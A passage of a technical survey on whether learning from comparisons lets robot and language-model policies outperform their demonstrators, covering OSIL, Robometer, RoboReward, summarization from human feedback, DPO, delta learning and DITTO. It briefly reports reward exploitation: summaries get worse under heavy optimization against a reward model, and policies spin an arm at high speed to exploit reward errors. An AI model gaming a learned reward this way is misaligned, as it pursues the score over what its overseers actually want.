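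In all six simulated tasks that Burnwal and colleagues used, the unsafe recordings had a higher average return than the main set. On a walking robot with a speed limit, the unsafe recordings had an average return of 4,007 and a safety cost of 616, compared with 2,810 and 125 for the main set. Ranking by return would therefore have favored the behavior that OSIL is meant to avoid. OSIL's comparisons add information about safety, and its cloning term does not push the policy to exceed its demonstrators' return.

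The OSIL experiments involved no physical robots. OSIL's policies generally had lower safety costs than those of other imitation algorithms, and similar costs to a method that was given the true rewards and costs. Burnwal and colleagues don't compare the policies directly with the demonstrations. However, OSIL was much safer than a policy trained simply to imitate the main set of demonstrations. That policy should be about as unsafe as the average demonstration, so OSIL was probably safer than the average demonstration. The experiments don't show whether it was safer than the safest one.

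Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, use written feedback instead of comparisons. Their method has three stages:

1. A program with hand-written rules examines each recorded action, using measurements such as the gripper's distance from an object. It writes a short critique of how far the task has progressed, whether the action is good and how to correct it.
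2. A small language model learns to predict the critique from the state and action, using both expert and mediocre recordings.
3. A policy learns to imitate the expert. It pays a penalty if its own action would make the critique of the expert's action less probable.

The penalty falls to zero once the policy's actions fit the critiques as well as the expert's do. The method therefore uses mediocre recordings to bring the policy closer to the expert's performance, but nothing in it pushes the policy beyond that level.

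On a simulated task of pushing two blocks into two target areas, the critiques raised the success rate from 34.4% for plain cloning to 47.2%. Switching to a diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, helped much more, raising the success rate to 83.6% without critiques and 88.0% with them.

The quality of the critiques also mattered. When the task was to put a lid on a box, plain cloning succeeded 54.8% of the time and cloning with critiques succeeded 80.4% of the time. The success rate fell to 55.6% when critiques were assigned to the wrong examples, and to 55.2% when OpenAI's o4-mini model wrote them. Most of the gain on this task came from what the people who wrote the rules knew about it. Yang and colleagues compared their policies only with other algorithms, and all eight of their tasks were simulated.

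### From simulated boats to real ones

A policy can also learn in a simulator and then move to a real machine. *SPLASH!* tested this with games of capture-the-flag between teams of two robotic boats. In the simulator, people chose tactics such as "attack" or "guard", and prewritten controllers steered the boats. They played 50 games against a scripted opponent and won 47.

A clone of the human players' tactical choices won 99 of 100 simulated games. A clone trained on the steering commands from the same 50 games won only 2. The first clone's win rate is higher than the players' 94%, but the players failed to win only three games, too few to show a real difference. Even if the difference is real, the clone used no learned reward.

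The reward learning builds on D-REX, with noise levels at which the cloned policy chose its tactics at random between 50% and 100% of the time. The researchers made several changes for a long game with an opponent:

- They compared whole games instead of snippets, keeping one state in every 40.
- They dropped any pair in which the noisier game had the better score or result.
- They trained the reward to be higher at the end of a won game than at the start, and lower at the end of a lost one.

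The last change is needed because D-REX's rule for pairing snippets favors rewards that rise as a game goes on, even for a losing team.

On games played better than any used in training, the reward learned in *SPLASH!* predicted the true score more accurately than D-REX's did. But the comparison is uneven, because *SPLASH!* used the game's score to remove bad labels and D-REX did not.

The researchers did not train a policy on this reward, so they didn't test whether it could lead to better play than the average or best demonstration. They tested the cloned policy on real boats on the Charles River in Boston, where it won one game, lost one and tied one against the scripted opponent. Three games are few, but this record would be very unlikely if the policy still won 99% of the time. The current sometimes pushed an attacking boat out of bounds. The boats never used the learned reward, although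 *SPLASH!* presents the trials as evidence that the method can learn accurate rewards for real-world tasks.

### How Robometer learns to score a robot

The best evidence from hardware comes from robots that practice in the real world while a model scores their attempts from video. Robometer learns to do this partly from comparisons:

1. **Collect recordings.** Liang and colleagues gathered over a million recordings, including 21 types of robot and videos of people. Each has a written instruction. Successful demonstrations have a final progress score of 1, some other attempts have a score between 0 and 1, and many failures have no score.
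2. **Create comparisons.** A program pairs a successful attempt with a failed or less complete attempt at the same task. It also pairs videos of two different tasks and marks the one that matches the instruction as better. Finally, it takes part of a successful video and plays some of it backward, so that the robot seems to undo its work, and marks the original as better. Nobody has to judge these pairs by hand.
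3. **Show the model two videos.** The model starts from Qwen3-VL-4B, an existing network that processes images and text. It receives eight frames from each video, so it can't use length as a clue to quality.
4. **Train three outputs together.** The model predicts which video is better, how far the task has progressed at each frame of the first video, and whether the task is complete.
5. **Score new attempts.** During practice, the model receives one video, and its progress estimate becomes the reward. Its success estimate determines when the attempt ends.

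The total loss is the sum of one loss for each output. For the comparison, the model produces a number z, and the loss is

-log σ(z) if the first video is better, or -log(1 - σ(z)) if the second is better

where σ is the logistic function. For progress, frame t of a successful video with T frames has a target of t/T, so the target halfway through is 0.5. For success, the target is 1 at the last frame and 0 before it.

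In T-REX, z would be the difference between the two videos' total rewards, so the network could correct a wrong comparison only by changing the rewards. Robometer computes z separately from the rewards. The comparisons affect the rewards only because all three outputs share most of the network, and the rewards can still be inconsistent with the comparisons.

The comparisons still helped. Liang and colleagues tested the model on recordings from new scenes, using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A model trained only on progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons without any failed attempts raised this to 0.54, and adding the failures raised it to 0.64. The model tracked progress within successful videos about as well as before, so the comparisons mainly helped it tell good attempts from bad ones.

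The pretrained network mattered even more. A version with the architecture of ReWiND, the 2025 reward model whose idea of reversed videos Robometer reuses, scored only 0.01.

### What happened on real robot arms

Lee and colleagues' RoboReward also scores video, but it learns from progress scores of 1 to 5 instead of comparisons. Most robot datasets contain few failures, so the team created more failure examples by cutting successful videos short or pairing them with instructions for a different task.

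Both studies used DSRL, a reinforcement learning method for diffusion policies, to improve a policy trained on demonstrations. The table shows success rates over 20 trials. The first two tasks come from Lee and colleagues and the last two from Liang and colleagues, who used a smaller version of RoboReward.

| Task | Before practice | With RoboReward | With Robometer | With human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
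| Put a toy monkey on a towel | 5% | 50% | – | 75% |
| Open a drawer | 10% | 80% | – | 90% |
| One-stage task | 20% | 55% | 85% | – |
| Two-stage task | 20% | 20% | 70% | – |

The gains over the original policies are large, and the first two rows show that a reward model can produce them without learning from comparisons. Robometer did better than RoboReward in the last two rows. According to Liang and colleagues, RoboReward often gave the full score when the robot did the wrong task, such as picking up the wrong object, which ended attempts early and reinforced the mistake. Robometer's advantage is clear on the two-stage task. On the one-stage task, it had 17 successes to RoboReward's 11, which is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.08).

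Comparisons may not be the main reason for this advantage, because Robometer also had far more training data. When Liang and colleagues trained it on RoboReward's data, its τ was 0.55, compared with 0.50 for RoboReward. They isolated the effect of comparisons on policy learning only in simulation, where two tasks took less practice when the reward model had learned from comparisons and failures.

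In simulation, Lee and colleagues also found that more accurate reward models led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. This seems to conflict with Tien and colleagues' finding that a reward can rank over 90% of test pairs correctly and still produce a useless policy. The results may differ because DSRL starts from an existing diffusion policy and only learns which random numbers to feed it, so the robot mostly chooses among actions that policy could already produce. This leaves less room to exploit errors in the reward than in Tien and colleagues' work, where policies could drift into behavior unlike anything in the data, such as spinning an arm at high speed.

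Liang and colleagues also used Robometer without having the robot practice. In one test, they trained policies for a small arm on a mixture of expert and poor demonstrations. With Robometer's rewards, the success rate averaged 2.4 times that of the best alternative. In another test, they used Robometer to pick useful segments from unlabeled recordings and trained a policy to imitate them, and its success rate averaged 4.5 times that of the best alternative. These ratios compare algorithms with each other, not with the people who made the recordings.

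### Reliability, speed and new abilities

Every policy in the table succeeded at least occasionally before practice, and practice made the robot arms more reliable. With Robometer, the arm learned to avoid collisions and stopped moving the wrong object. Because DSRL chooses among the original policy's actions, these experiments are only weak evidence that scored practice can teach a robot something it could never do before.

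The two studies also don't show that the robots outperformed their demonstrators. When a task is scored only as success or failure, no policy can beat a successful demonstration. The average demonstration is nearly as hard to beat, because robot datasets consist mostly of successes. An 85% success rate is below that average. But people often leave their failed attempts out of a dataset, so a robot could be more reliable than its operators without the data showing it. Finding out would require a count of the operators' failures on the same task, which neither study reports.

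Both studies mainly report success rates, though completion times would allow a finer comparison. Robometer's training also does little to distinguish fast successes from slow ones, because both end with a progress score of 1 and the program in step 2 never ranks one complete success above another. A learner that discounts later rewards could still favor finishing sooner.

Chen and colleagues' table-tennis arm beat its demonstrations on a finer measure, the speed of successful shots. Other improvements may be harder to score from video. Liang and colleagues point out that Robometer can't directly detect contact forces or whether a grip is stable, so it may miss a mistake until the effect is visible, such as when the robot drops the object.

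## Can comparisons lift a language model above the text it learned from?

Judges can check whether a learner has outperformed its demonstrators more easily with text than with robots, because they can read a model's answer next to a person's.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The prompt is the starting state, each token is an action, and the finished response is the trajectory. The writer of the training text is the demonstrator, and training the model to predict that text is behavior cloning, which language model researchers call supervised fine-tuning. Judges usually compare two complete responses to the same prompt, so whether they judge by partial return or by regret matters less than it does with short robot clips.

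### Summaries that readers preferred to the originals

Reddit users often add a short summary to a long post. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used 123,169 posts with such summaries as demonstrations. They point out that supervised fine-tuning doesn't distinguish between important errors, such as an invented fact, and unimportant ones, such as a different choice of synonym. Their method adds human comparisons:

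1. Fine-tune a language model on the users' summaries.
2. Show hired labelers two summaries of the same post and ask which is better. The summaries come from the current model, earlier models and the post's author, among other sources.
3. Train a reward model on the answers with the Bradley-Terry loss.
4. Use PPO to increase the predicted reward, with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model.

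They repeated the comparisons and training in batches and released 64,832 comparisons. Labelers chose the summary from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with comparisons over the Reddit user's own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only supervised fine-tuning, the figure was 43%. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with comparisons did better than both. Its summaries were longer than the Reddit users', which accounted for about five points of its score, but labelers still preferred them about 65% of the time after a correction for length.

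This is good evidence that the model outperformed its average demonstrator. Each post had only one human summary, so the study doesn't show whether the model could beat the best of several.

Who judges the summaries also matters. The researchers trained the labelers to judge how well a summary conveys the post to someone who hasn't read it, and the same labeling operation supplied the comparisons used in the model's training. The Reddit users never received these instructions and may have had other aims. The labelers' preferences weren't peculiar to them, though, since they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

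Like Christiano and colleagues, Stiennon and colleagues collected new comparisons as the model improved. When they optimized more heavily against an earlier reward model, the summaries first improved and then got worse, until higher predicted reward corresponded to lower human preference. The reward models were also biased toward longer summaries. When a labeler had improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

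Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of labelers' time. The study had no baseline in which people spent the same effort writing better summaries for the model to imitate, so it doesn't show which use of their time would have helped more.

### Comparisons without a separate reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train on comparisons without a separate reward model, a method known as DPO. As before, with a penalty of strength β for diverging from a reference model π₀, the best policy gives a response y a probability proportional to π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β). Solving for the reward r shows that every policy π implies a reward of β·log[π(y)/π₀(y)], plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the Bradley-Terry loss becomes -log σ(β·log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)]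 - β·log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)]), where y⁺ is the better response, y⁻ is the worse one and σ is the logistic function. Minimizing this loss makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that DPO is more stable than reinforcement learning and much simpler to implement. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the two implied rewards widens, so training can move the model beyond imitating the better response.

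### Learning from two weak answers

The closest counterpart of T-REX for language models is delta learning. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can improve by learning from the difference in quality between two responses, the "delta", even if neither is better than the model's own responses and imitating the better one would make the model worse. The paper tests this hypothesis on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

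They first tested this with a deliberately simple measure of quality, the number of bold section headings. Before training, a small Llama model wrote 5.9 headings per response. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that ranked three headings above two raised it to 81.1, with the model turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the number to 1.1. The comparisons determined whether the model wrote more or fewer headings, but didn't set a target number.

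In the main experiment, the student was Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a model already trained with supervised fine-tuning. For each of 264,806 prompts, a small model wrote the response labeled better and an even smaller model from the same family wrote the one labeled worse, and nobody checked whether the labels were right. The original Tülu 3 recipe used responses from much larger models, and GPT-4o's ratings of those responses cost about $10,000.

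The student averaged 57.2 on 11 standard tests before this training. The last two columns of the table below split the tests by whether the writer of the better responses had outscored the student.

| Pairs | Average score of the better writer | Student's average after DPO | Mean gain where the writer was no better | Mean gain where the writer was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 1.3 (7 tests) | 8.4 (4 tests) |
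| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 1.4 (10 tests) | 8.7 (1 test) |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 2.6 (4 tests) | 8.1 (7 tests) |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 | – | – |

All three cheap datasets raised the student's average above that of Qwen 3B, the model that wrote the better responses, and the best of them matched the original dataset. But the student's largest gains came on tests where Qwen 3B was already ahead. In mathematics, for example, Qwen 3B scored 63.1 and the student improved from 31.2 to 42.6, which could be ordinary learning from a better example. The student may also have had the most room to improve on these tests, so the table doesn't prove that it was copying.

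On tests where the writer was no better, the student still usually improved, but by much less. Geng and colleagues ran a stricter check in which Llama-3.1-8B learned to prefer its own responses to those of a 3B model, so none of the better responses came from a model stronger than the student. The student's average score on eight tests rose only slightly, from 63.9 to 64.3. Supervised fine-tuning on its own responses lowered the average to 62.7, and reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2.

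Imitation did worse in a similar test with responses from older, weaker models. Supervised fine-tuning on the better responses lowered the same Llama model's average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. Supervised fine-tuning on responses from Qwen models of different sizes helped the Tülu student only when the Qwen model was stronger than the student.

Most of the 11 tests have known answers or automatic checks, so their scores depend little on a judge's taste. The main exception is AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares responses. The best pairs raised the student's score on that test from 12.2 to 36.1, about a third of its total gain.

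### Why can two bad teachers help?

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for a simple classifier. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and it labels a point "yes" if the point lies on the side that direction points toward. The model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the correct one. An angle of 36° gives 80% accuracy, 54° gives 70% and 72° gives 60%.

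Suppose the student is 80% accurate and learns to prefer the labels of a 70% teacher to those of a 60% teacher. On average, training moves the student along the difference between the two teachers' directions, each scaled to length 1. This difference has a component of cos 54° - cos 72° = 0.28 in the correct direction. The component is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate than the second, however inaccurate both are.

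The difference also includes the teachers' errors. Training starts to help the student if

(α₁ - α₂)(1 - α₀²) > α₀ · overlap

where α₀, α₁ and α₂ are the cosines of the angles for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. The overlap measures how much the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's own error. If the better teacher shares the student's mistake and the worse one doesn't, preferring the better teacher can strengthen the mistake.

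Random errors in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the overlap is usually small. In this example, 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of possible teacher pairs to help. But real language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors may overlap more than random ones do.

Training also has to stop in time. If all the errors in the example are exactly perpendicular, the student's accuracy can rise from 80% to about 80.2% at most. If training continues indefinitely, accuracy falls to about 57%, worse than either teacher. The theorem shows how weak pairs can help, but it doesn't explain gains as large as those in the experiments.

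### When a larger model is the wrong judge of quality

Delta learning assumes that a larger model writes better responses, much as D-REX assumes that less noise means better behavior. GPT-4o's labels matched the ranking by size for 80.5% of the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs. Training on those labels instead gave a similar average score (62.9 compared with 63.4) but made the student's responses to the AlpacaEval prompts about 200 characters longer. Geng and colleagues attribute this to language-model judges' known bias toward long answers. Ranking by size avoided that bias here, since the larger model's responses were shorter on average (709 tokens compared with 777). The smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit, which may have inflated its average.

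Geng and colleagues also tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Gains generally grew with the difference in quality, as rated by GPT-4o, until that difference reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, and then leveled off. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model made the student worse. During training, the student became less likely to produce both the better and the worse responses. Geng and colleagues suspect that both were much better than the student's own, so DPO was teaching it to avoid good behavior.

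A larger model can also be better than a smaller one at most tasks but worse at an important one. Qwen 3B was easier than Qwen 1.5B to trick into answering harmful requests. After training on pairs of their responses, the student's average score for resisting such tricks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suggest that the score fell because the larger model was the less safe of the two. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3B resisted better than Llama 1B, and training on their pairs still lowered the student's score to 82.0. The original Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1, so the prompts that all these datasets share may be partly responsible.

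Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach with a newer student, Qwen3-8B, in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*. They trained it separately with each of three pairs of weaker models, which raised its average on four reasoning tests from 72.5 to between 73.3 and 77.2. Combining the three updates raised it to 79.3. The tests are scored against known solutions, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's preferences.

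The labels were unreliable for individual pairs. Only about a fifth of the pairs contained one correct and one incorrect answer, and in the reasoning data the larger model was right in about 66% of those. That is similar to the crowd workers' accuracy in Beam Rider, but with 7,473 prompts instead of 12 games, random mistakes had more chance to average out.

Sun and colleagues also report failures. On tasks that required searching for information, DPO reduced the share of correctly formatted responses from 97% to 83%. Switching to a method that also imitates the better response restored it to 97%. With pairs from ZeroSearch, a family of models trained on a simulated search engine, the student's score on one search test fell by 1.3 points. The researchers suspect that the larger and smaller ZeroSearch models had trained on tasks of different difficulty and learned different habits, so the larger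 one wasn't simply a better version of the smaller.

*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in mathematical reasoning. An 8B student model got worse when trained to imitate a weak 7B model's solutions, but improved when trained with DPO on pairs that ranked the 7B model's solutions above a 3B model's. The gain was similar when the pairs came from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 and were labeled by whether the final answer was correct.

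Another experiment by Lee and colleagues raises doubts about how much the order of the responses matters. They took solutions from a single 4B model and labeled the pairs by their final answers. Ranking correct answers above incorrect ones raised the student's average in mathematics from about 71.1% to 73.0%. Ranking incorrect answers above correct ones also raised it, to at least 71.9%. They conclude that much of the useful signal is in the quality of the reasoning and not in the final answer. But incorrect solutions presumably contain worse reasoning on average, so this doesn't easily explain why the backward labels helped. Part of the gain may come from preference training itself, whatever the order. Geng and colleagues' reversed pairs did lower the student's score, so the order mattered there, but without a test of reversed pairs, a gain of a point or two is weak evidence for delta learning.

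### Ranking a user's own writing first

Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, create a ranking from fewer than ten examples of a user's writing. Their method, DITTO, works as follows:

1. Briefly fine-tune a language model on the examples.
2. Have the model write several responses to each example's prompt.
3. Rank the user's examples above all the model's responses, and rank responses by later versions of the model above those by earlier versions.
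4. Train the model on these comparisons with DPO, then repeat from step 2.

Like D-REX, DITTO turns a few demonstrations into as many comparisons as training requires. In each batch, 70% of comparisons rank a demonstration above the current model's responses, 20% rank a demonstration above an earlier version's responses, and 10% rank a later version's responses above an earlier version's. The comparisons between versions depend on the model improving each time, which Shaikh and colleagues found was usually true but can't guarantee.

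The DITTO paper states that its method can outperform the demonstrator, and it adapts Brown and colleagues' theorem to support this. But the adapted theorem's condition is mathematically equivalent to its conclusion. The standard formula for the best policy under a penalty implies that the left side of the condition's inequality minus the right side equals the model's expected reward minus the demonstrations' average reward. The condition therefore holds only when the model beats the demonstrations, and it doesn't show when that will happen.

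DITTO also assumes that the user's policy has the highest possible expected reward, which would mean the model can't surpass it on average. If the assumption is false, some of the model's responses may be better than the user's examples, but DITTO will still label them as worse. This suits its main purpose of matching a particular person's style, but makes it harder for the model to surpass that person.

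In a user study, 16 people edited emails written by GPT-4, and DITTO learned from the edited emails. Its win rate was 12 percentage points higher than that of supervised fine-tuning and 23.9 points higher than that of a model given the examples in its prompt. These figures show that DITTO imitated the participants better than the other two methods did, but they don't show that it wrote better emails than the participants.
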